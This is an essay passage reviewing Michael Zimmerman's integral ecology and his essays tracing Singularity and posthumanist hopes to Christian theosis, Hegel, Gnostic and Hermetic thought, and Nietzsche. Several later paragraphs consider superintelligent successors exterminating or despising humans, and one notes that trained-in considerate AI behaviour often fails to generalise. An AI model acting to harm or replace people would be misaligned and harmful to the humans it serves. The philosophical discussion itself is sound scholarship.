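*Integral Ecology* (2009), which Zimmerman wrote with the integral theorist Sean Esbjörn-Hargens, runs to nearly 800 pages. A short companion paper, *An Overview of Integral Ecology* (Esbjörn-Hargens and Zimmerman, 2009), opens with the complaint that ecology has split into so many schools that their members have often never heard of one another. It counts more than 200 perspectives on the natural world and sorts them with Wilber's four quadrants, which are based on the idea that anything alive has an inner and an outer side and is both an individual and a member of a group.

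| Quadrant | A frog in a pond | Toxic emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, inner | Its sensations of warm and cold water, pain and pleasure | What people feel and believe about the pollution |
| Individual, outer | Its body, senses and movements | The damage to cells, organs and organisms, and the daily habits that add to it |
| Group, inner | The signals it exchanges with other frogs and other animals | The religions, worldviews and values of the people involved |
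| Group, outer | Its place in the pond's food web | The food chain that carries the poison, and the economic and political structures behind its release |

An ecologist who dissects frogs and samples the water covers only the two outer quadrants. Esbjörn-Hargens and Zimmerman hold that the frog *itself* has all four perspectives. A frog that misreads a fox and jumps at the wrong moment is likely to be eaten, so interpretation matters to frogs as well as to people. They call this shared world of signals a "culture", while granting that frogs don't reflect on it. That word is a stretch, and so is the claim that a frog perceives ecological dynamics, but the example has a moral purpose. If a frog has an inner life, it is a *member* of the pond and not merely a part of it, so its well-being matters even when the ecosystem would do just as well without it.

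With people, the inner quadrants explain why the parties to a dispute can disagree about whether there is a problem at all. An environmentalist sees poison in a smokestack, but many people in developing countries whose jobs depend on heavy industry see economic opportunity, as Americans did through much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Zimmerman adds that people often start to regard the smoke as a problem only after reaching a certain level of prosperity, although developing countries have environmentalists too. Similarly, during the fight over the spotted owl in the mid-1990s, deep ecologists saw logging as a moral wrong, while loggers saw it as their living. Many Oregon loggers had a bumper sticker that read, "Are you an environmentalist ..."

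An ordinary public hearing would already bring these people together. Integral ecologists add a checklist, which should stop the meeting from treating the matter as purely technical, and they try to explain any solution in terms of each audience's values. Esbjörn-Hargens and Zimmerman estimate that 30–40% of American adults hold traditional values, 30–50% modern ones and 10–30% postmodern ones. A planner might therefore defend the same emissions limit as care for God's creation in one town and as a way to reduce hospital bills in another. This is sensible, but a good mediator does much of it without a theory of quadrants.

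The method is least helpful when one side has to lose. Ivakhiv explains that the book distinguishes three kinds of value. A rock, a tree and a person have equal "ground" value, because each is a manifestation of Spirit. Simpler forms of life have more "extrinsic" value, because more depends on them, while complex ones have more "intrinsic" value, so a human life is worth more than a mushroom's. In the logging dispute, the forest has more extrinsic value and the loggers have more intrinsic value, and the book gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

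The case studies in *Integral Ecology* cover marine fisheries in Hawaii, community development in El Salvador and the campaign to protect Canada's Great Bear Rainforest. MacDowell, in *A Paradigmatic Review of Integral Ecology*, objects that all three apply the framework only to human beings and leave out the inner lives of animals, though attention to these is supposed to be the method's special contribution. She adds that the rainforest study doesn't examine why the campaign protected less land than the study's author had wanted. Schroll likes the emphasis on inner experience but doubts that synthesizing academic sources will reconcile the opposing sides.

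### Does ranking cultures justify domination?

Many postmodernists and deep ecologists reject any ranking of cultures or species because rulers have so often used rankings to excuse exploitation. Zimmerman replies by distinguishing two sorts of hierarchy. A *dominator* hierarchy, such as white supremacy, licenses those at the top to exploit those below. A *categorical* hierarchy only describes levels of complexity. For example, cells are more complex than the molecules they contain, but this doesn't imply a right to oppress them. He also points out that environmentalists who say they reject hierarchy still think their view of nature is better than an oil company's, and that professors have to assume some perspectives are better than others when they grade papers.

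The argument succeeds against people who say that all ranking is oppressive, but it is weaker as a defence of ranking whole cultures. Modern France doesn't contain a tribal society in the way a cell contains molecules. Colonial governments also described their subjects as less developed, which sounds like a categorical hierarchy, and then used the description to dominate them. Zimmerman wants moderns to affirm traditional cultures and encourage them to develop their own versions of modernity. That is far from colonialism, but it still assumes that moderns know how traditional cultures ought to develop. The comparison with grading has the same problem, since students, unlike these cultures, have enrolled in the course.

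The book's ranking of eight "eco-selves", or ways of relating to nature, makes the worry more concrete. The Eco-Guardian is at the bottom and the Eco-Sage at the top. In *Ecological selves (Integral Ecology week 6)*, another post from 2011, Ivakhiv asks why someone who exploits nature out of greed should stand three levels above someone who regards nature as ensouled. The book lists ecofeminism among its examples for the lowest level, and "Michael Zimmerman's environmental philosophy" among those for the seventh. Ivakhiv thinks Zimmerman and his co-author can't offer mutual understanding while reserving a higher position for themselves, and he is right that people who learn they have been placed at the lowest level may leave the discussion.

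Zimmerman ranks everyone who lives in a society by level of consciousness, but he only needs to rank practices to say that modernity was right about slavery and wrong in its treatment of rivers.

### The evidence for the stages

In 2014 Zimmerman wrote, without giving a source, that 70% of the human population remains at the traditional or premodern stage. *Integral Ecology* gives the same percentage for the share of American adults at the traditional and modern stages combined. The shares in the companion paper do have sources, including research by Willett Kempton and colleagues on American environmental values. But a survey that finds traditional, modern and postmodern values in one country shows only that people disagree. Showing that people pass through these outlooks in a fixed order would take studies that follow the same people for years.

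Some evidence conflicts with the book's account, in which people first care about themselves, then their group, then all humanity and only then the planet. Ivakhiv notes that the book itself cites research, including work by Stephen Kellert and Peter Kahn, suggesting that attitudes to nature don't inherently correspond to attitudes to people. He also mentions totemic societies, whose members have often identified more closely with certain animals than with neighbouring clans. The book describes young people on a six-week outdoor programme developing through five of the eight eco-selves, and Ivakhiv asks whether anyone checked that they did so in sequence. The book even treats the Soviet Union's failure as a lesson that societies cannot skip stages, which he thinks trivializes the matter.

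Markus raises a harder problem in *Pitfalls of Wilberian Ecology*. Hunter-gatherers, near the bottom of the developmental ladder, lived in better balance with nature than anyone since, while industrial societies, with the most ecological awareness, do the most damage. Esbjörn-Hargens and Zimmerman attribute the hunter-gatherers' balance to small populations and simple tools. Markus replies that, if so, material conditions protect nature, not higher consciousness. This doesn't quite follow, because billions of people with industrial technology may need a restraint that small bands of hunter-gatherers didn't. But the objection does show that a society can be more morally developed and still do more ecological damage. Markus's own conclusion, that industrial civilization has no solution to its ecological problems, is at least as sweeping as anything in the book.

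Even the critics found things to admire. Markus called the book serious and inspiring and felt better informed for having read it. MacDowell, the most hostile of them, welcomed its case for combining objective and subjective research methods. Ivakhiv thought few environmental theorists knew the field as well as Zimmerman and his co-author, and suggested treating their scheme as a map of other methods. He would keep their stages only as loose, overlapping "waves", a word they use themselves but apply inconsistently.

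MacDowell's best objection concerns ecofascism. Near the end, the book applies the word to the view that people should protect the web of life from harmful humans "at whatever cost". That view is alarming, but it involves neither race nor martial values, so it isn't ecofascism by Zimmerman's earlier and better definition, from 1995, which included both.

At the end of his 2014 retrospective in *The Trumpeter*, Zimmerman conceded that he had been too critical of modernity when he embraced deep ecology, and at times too critical of deep ecology when he moved on to integral thinking. He called the second error "regrettable" and said deep ecology was still an important voice. He had learned from Wilber to watch for this habit of disparaging a position in order to leave it. He also expected that a more inclusive perspective would eventually surpass integral ecology.

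## How Zimmerman came to the Singularity, and what he argued

A year before *Integral Ecology* appeared, Zimmerman published the first of several essays on the Singularity. The subject seems remote from ecological topics such as frogs and logging disputes, and he says little in the essays about how he came to it.

### From Mack to Kurzweil

Before he wrote about the Singularity, Zimmerman worked with John Mack on reported alien abductions in the Program for Extraordinary Experience Research. Mack, who had won a Pulitzer Prize for a biography of T. E. Lawrence, would say only that the reports were an authentic mystery. Zimmerman wrote about society's tendency to suppress knowledge of such reports in "The 'Alien Abduction' Phenomenon" (1997). "Encountering Alien Otherness" (2003) describes their decade of research and the risk Mack had taken with his reputation.

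Biographical accounts say Zimmerman turned to AI after Mack's death in 2004. His ten years spent on alleged visitors with superior powers may have prepared him to think about AI, since both subjects involve being at the mercy of minds one cannot understand. This is a guess, because the essays of 2008 and 2011 mention neither Mack nor abductions.

The notes to the first essay, Zimmerman's *The Singularity* (2008), are better evidence. On 29 May 2007 he consulted an online encyclopedia's article on transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. The same day he consulted an address on creation by the Orthodox patriarch Bartholomew, which interested him because it bore on environmental stewardship. He looked up most of his posthumanist sources in January 2008. An access date shows only when someone last opened a page, but these suggest that he was reading about transhumanism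 and Christian theology together, with the environment still in mind.

He may also have come to the subject in other ways. He had compared Nietzsche's Overman with Heidegger's authentic self as early as 1976. Frank Tipler, author of *The Physics of Immortality*, was a mathematics professor at Tulane. DeLashmutt's *A Better Life Through Information Technology?* groups Tipler with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as writers who give technology ultimate significance. Zimmerman cites Tipler's book, though nothing in the essays shows that Tipler drew him to the topic.

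Zimmerman became less suspicious of technology. "I once regarded modern technology primarily with suspicion," he wrote in *Last Man or Overman?* (2011), where he also called Heidegger's view of technology overstated. Someone who still held Heidegger's view would have had little reason to examine the posthumanists' hopes, because he would already have thought them mistaken.

### From St Paul to a universe that wakes up

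The 2008 essay starts with the prediction. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, borrowed the word "singularity" from the physics of black holes. Events beyond a black hole's event horizon can't be seen from outside, and Vinge thought the future would be similarly hidden once intelligence far above the human level existed. According to *Dream of Transhumanism*, Kurzweil adopted Vinge's language but used it less cautiously.

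Kurzweil expects genetic engineering, nanotechnology, robotics and AI to produce transhumans (humans greatly enhanced by technology) and later posthumans, who will not need a biological body. If they can travel faster than light, posthumans will spread through the universe and turn its matter into something that thinks. The universe will then "wake up", which Kurzweil calls "about as close to God as I can imagine". Zimmerman remarks in a note that people keep predicting what posthumans will do, despite having said that nobody can know. This inconsistency deserved more than a note, because if posthumans' actions are unknowable, nobody can promise that a posthuman future will be good.

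Zimmerman argues that posthumanists draw, knowingly or not, on **theosis**, the Christian teaching that humans can become godlike through God's grace. St Paul wrote to the Romans that the whole creation groans as if in childbirth and hopes to be set free from corruption. Zimmerman finds that Paul and Kurzweil both believe that humans will not remain bound to mortal flesh forever and that their release will free the rest of the cosmos too. But Paul expected God to redeem the body, as Christ's transfigured body had foreshadowed, whereas Kurzweil expects to leave the body behind. Paul also regarded the change as a gift that people could prepare for by penitence and prayer but could not bring about themselves.

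About a thousand years ago, Europeans began to make inventions that noticeably improved their lives. Theologians came to see these inventions as evidence that humans could recover some of the power over nature that Adam had lost, although the soul's salvation still depended on God.

Martin Luther wrote in 1515 that "God becomes man, in order that man should become God." He ranked fallen humans below worms and thought that only grace, not their own efforts, could raise them to divinity. Athanasius of Alexandria had used a version of the formula in the fourth century. What matters to Zimmerman is that Luther tied God's history to humanity's, and that G. W. F. Hegel, a Lutheran who studied theology at Tübingen, took the idea much further.

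Hegel's word **Geist** means the mind or spirit that becomes fully conscious of itself through human history, and he identified it with God. On his account, God is incomplete at the beginning and becomes fully God through humans, rather than giving them divinity from outside. Geist first sets up nature, which seems entirely foreign to it and which Hegel described as "petrified intelligence". Conscious beings then arise and study nature. When an astronomer discovers that the planets obey a law that reason can grasp, Geist, working through the astronomer, recognizes itself in what had looked alien. The process is more painful in politics, art and religion, where each way of life breaks down and gives way to another that preserves part of it. Geist reaches its goal when it knows itself to be free, which for Hegel happens in a modern constitutional state.

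In Kurzweil's similar story, the universe became aware of itself through humans and will become completely aware through what they build. Zimmerman points out that technology plays a far larger role in Kurzweil's version, and that successors with much greater powers replace humans, whereas Hegel's Geist reaches its goal in humanity itself.

The replacement of humans seems the more important difference. Hegel called history a slaughter-bench, but in his version people at the end still enjoy the freedom for which earlier generations suffered. In Kurzweil's version, there may be no humans left to enjoy it. Zimmerman points out that posthumans might exterminate humans in pursuit of cosmic dominance, much as humans have exterminated other species. Hegel wrote that a great historical figure must trample many an innocent flower, and Zimmerman asks whether posthumanists would have to do the same.

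Zimmerman's summaries are long and sympathetic, but they are not endorsements. He argues that posthumanists have inherited a religious idea, without claiming that the idea is true. The essay's subtitle is a question, "A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?" He ends by asking whether posthumanists might be deluded about what drives them, and whether the wish to escape mortal flesh uses up energy that people could put into restoring a damaged planet. He also mentions the biologist Stanley Salthe, who argues that the universe is running down towards equilibrium and that evolution is a roundabout way of getting there, which would mean that the universe will not wake up.

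### Gnostics, the Overman and Heidegger

Zimmerman (2009), in *Religious Motifs in Technological Posthumanism*, looked for further ancestors of posthumanism. The philosopher Karl Löwith had argued that modern people took over Christian ideas, such as history's progress towards perfection, and put themselves in God's place. Hans Blumenberg replied that modernity has aims of its own, and that modern thinkers gave new answers to questions Christianity had left behind. Zimmerman thinks both neglected esoteric traditions. Gnostics held that an evil or incompetent lesser god had imprisoned human souls in bodies, while Hermetic writers held that humans could acquire the knowledge to transform creation. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin had listed six attitudes of modern Gnostics: they are dissatisfied, blame the way the world is organized, believe salvation is possible, expect it to come through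 a historical process, think human action can bring it about, and believe they are now discovering the necessary knowledge. Zimmerman finds a posthumanist version of each. But he reports that Voegelin later admitted to having put too many movements under one name, and he concludes that only the posthumanists' low opinion of the body is really Gnostic, while their ambition to control nature is Hermetic.

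In his 2011 essay, Zimmerman asks whether posthumanists are entitled to claim Nietzsche, whose prophet Zarathustra called man a bridge to the Overman. Nietzsche's views differ from theirs in several ways. He cared about dying at the right time, not about living longer. Zarathustra wants people to say yes to life exactly as it has been, even if it recurs forever, and to "remain faithful to the Earth". The Overman was supposed to emerge from a spiritual struggle, not from engineering. But Nietzsche also despised the "last man", who wants only comfort and safety, and posthumanists do offer a dangerous goal that demands sacrifice. He thought that all life seeks power, so it isn't clear on what principle he could have objected to powerful artificial offspring. Zimmerman imagines him reacting with contempt at first and then coming round "with an enormous laugh". Zimmerman concludes that Nietzsche's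 approval doesn't matter, because posthumanists mostly use his name for "intellectual cover and panache".

Zimmerman took up Heidegger's side of the question in "Heidegger on Techno-Posthumanism", a chapter in *Perfecting Human Futures* (Hurlbut and Tirosh-Samuelson, 2016). Its subtitle asks whether the project is a revolt against finitude or "doing what comes naturally". He had already complained, in a note to the 2008 essay, that discussions of intelligence usually leave out finitude. He argued there that life matters to a living thing partly because it can die, so understanding consciousness requires understanding mortality. If that is right, an immortal successor might know everything about a river without the river mattering to it. But a posthuman would still be in one place rather than another, with a finite supply of energy, and something could presumably destroy it. Kurzweil himself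 says that evolution never reaches an infinite level, so his posthumans would still be finite in some ways. Someone who doubts that they could hold open Heidegger's clearing needs to explain why death in particular is necessary.

### Does a religious ancestry matter?

Resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Zimmerman compares Kurzweil's vision with those of St Paul, Hegel, the Gnostics, the Hermetic writers and Joachim of Fiore, a medieval abbot who divided history into three ages. If one vision resembles so many others, resemblances must be fairly easy to find. Voegelin's six attitudes would also fit many of the radical environmentalists Zimmerman once supported. They were dissatisfied with the world, blamed its problems on the way it was organized and thought a new understanding of nature could save it.

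Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, proposed another ancestor in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared Moravec and Kurzweil with the writers of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, who felt alienated from a corrupt world and expected a new one, where the saved would live in purified bodies. Because an apocalypse promises believers a place in the new world, his account better fits people who hope to upload their minds, while Zimmerman's better fits people who are content to be replaced. Geraci also spent time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University and asked what such promises do for a field's prestige and funding. Zimmerman offers no comparable evidence of how the ideas reached the people who now hold them. For example, he doesn't show that Kurzweil drew on Hegel, directly or indirectly.

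His best evidence is Kurzweil's own language, because Kurzweil talks freely about God and calls the escape from biological thinking "an essentially spiritual quest". The evidence about other people is thinner. Zimmerman quotes a stem-cell researcher who described a breakthrough as the Holy Grail, but that is a common figure of speech. Many transhumanists deny any religious content. Max More, one of the movement's leading figures, wrote "No more gods, no more faith," and Riccardo Campa, an Italian transhumanist, warned that the Singularity could become the basis of a new salvation religion. Kurzweil answers that worry by saying that humans have to do the work themselves and can't wait for salvation.

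These denials don't refute Zimmerman, since people can inherit an idea without knowing where it came from. But the phrase "wittingly or unwittingly" makes his thesis very hard to test. The wish to escape death doesn't need a Christian source, since it appears in the much older story of Gilgamesh. The belief that history's goal is for the whole universe to become conscious through human effort is much less likely to have arisen independently, because it is far more specific. Zimmerman's thesis is therefore plausible for Kurzweil but doubtful for transhumanists in general.

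Even if the ancestry is real, it wouldn't show that the prediction is false. Zimmerman quotes Nietzsche's suggestion that the sciences would never have grown without magicians and alchemists to create a thirst for hidden powers, and nobody rejects chemistry for that reason. Zimmerman had already refused to condemn deep ecology for its resemblance to Heidegger's thought. The philosopher Eric Steinhart, in "The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind" (2012), treats the overlap with religion as promising and suggests that things that once belonged to revealed religion may now belong to computer science.

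The historian David Noble, whom Zimmerman cites, drew a harsher conclusion in *The Religion of Technology*. He called this religion a menace because its followers want to transcend human needs instead of meeting them. That may be a good objection to their aims, but it does not depend on their ideas having Christian origins. Those origins are more useful as a warning about how the followers might act. Zimmerman observes that people have often committed atrocities when convinced they were carrying out God's will. In the 2009 essay he imagines fanatical posthumanists treating individual liberty as outmoded, as Soviet Marxists and National Socialists did when they promised a higher type of human.

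### Would greater intelligence bring goodness?

Kurzweil expects posthumans to become morally better as they become more intelligent. His friend Bill Joy, who co-founded Sun Microsystems, feared that robots might regard people as little better than vermin. Zimmerman sees no necessary link between intelligence and goodness, citing the German doctors who carried out gruesome experiments on prisoners under the Nazis. Their example shows that a highly trained intellect can exist without compassion. The two might still tend to go together, but Kurzweil needs a strong connection if humanity's survival is to depend on it.

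Zimmerman also doubts that compassion can exist without a mortal body. In a note to the 2008 essay, he described a stage beyond the self-interested use of intelligence that many spiritual traditions call "heart-opening". The idea recalls Wilber's stages of development. If heart-opening depends on an organic body, posthumans could not achieve it unless someone designed an equivalent for silicon bodies. In 2011 he connected compassion with the human capacity to resonate with others' suffering, a capacity produced by millions of years of mammalian evolution. He asked whether beings without access to the "poignancy of mortal life" would be more likely to look on humans with contempt.

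The Nazi doctors pose a problem for this second argument, because they had mortal bodies and a mammalian inheritance, and these didn't make them compassionate. Embodiment is clearly not sufficient for compassion, though it could still be necessary. But Zimmerman doesn't distinguish the ability to suffer from the certainty of death, and resonating with someone else's pain seems to require only the first. A being that could be hurt but would never die might fully understand the pain of a burned hand, even if it had trouble understanding grief.

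The Christian tradition Zimmerman traces contains a better argument than the one he uses. In Luther's theology, God takes on a mortal body and dies in it, and only then can humans become godlike. The successors Kurzweil predicts would acquire godlike power without ever having been vulnerable. Zimmerman doesn't treat this as proof that they would be cruel. In 2011 he even asks why engineers couldn't discover which brain states go with wise compassion and build them into transhumans, perhaps along with artificial memories.

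Developers can now test part of this on AI models, which have no mortal bodies. Training them to behave considerately does change what they do, though the effect often fails to carry over to situations unlike those in the training. Even reliably good conduct would not show whether a model feels compassion. A nurse who feels nothing can treat a patient as carefully as one who is moved by the patient's pain, and a model trained on human accounts of kindness could likewise act kindly without feeling anything. A being that did feel compassion could also behave badly out of fear or poor judgement.
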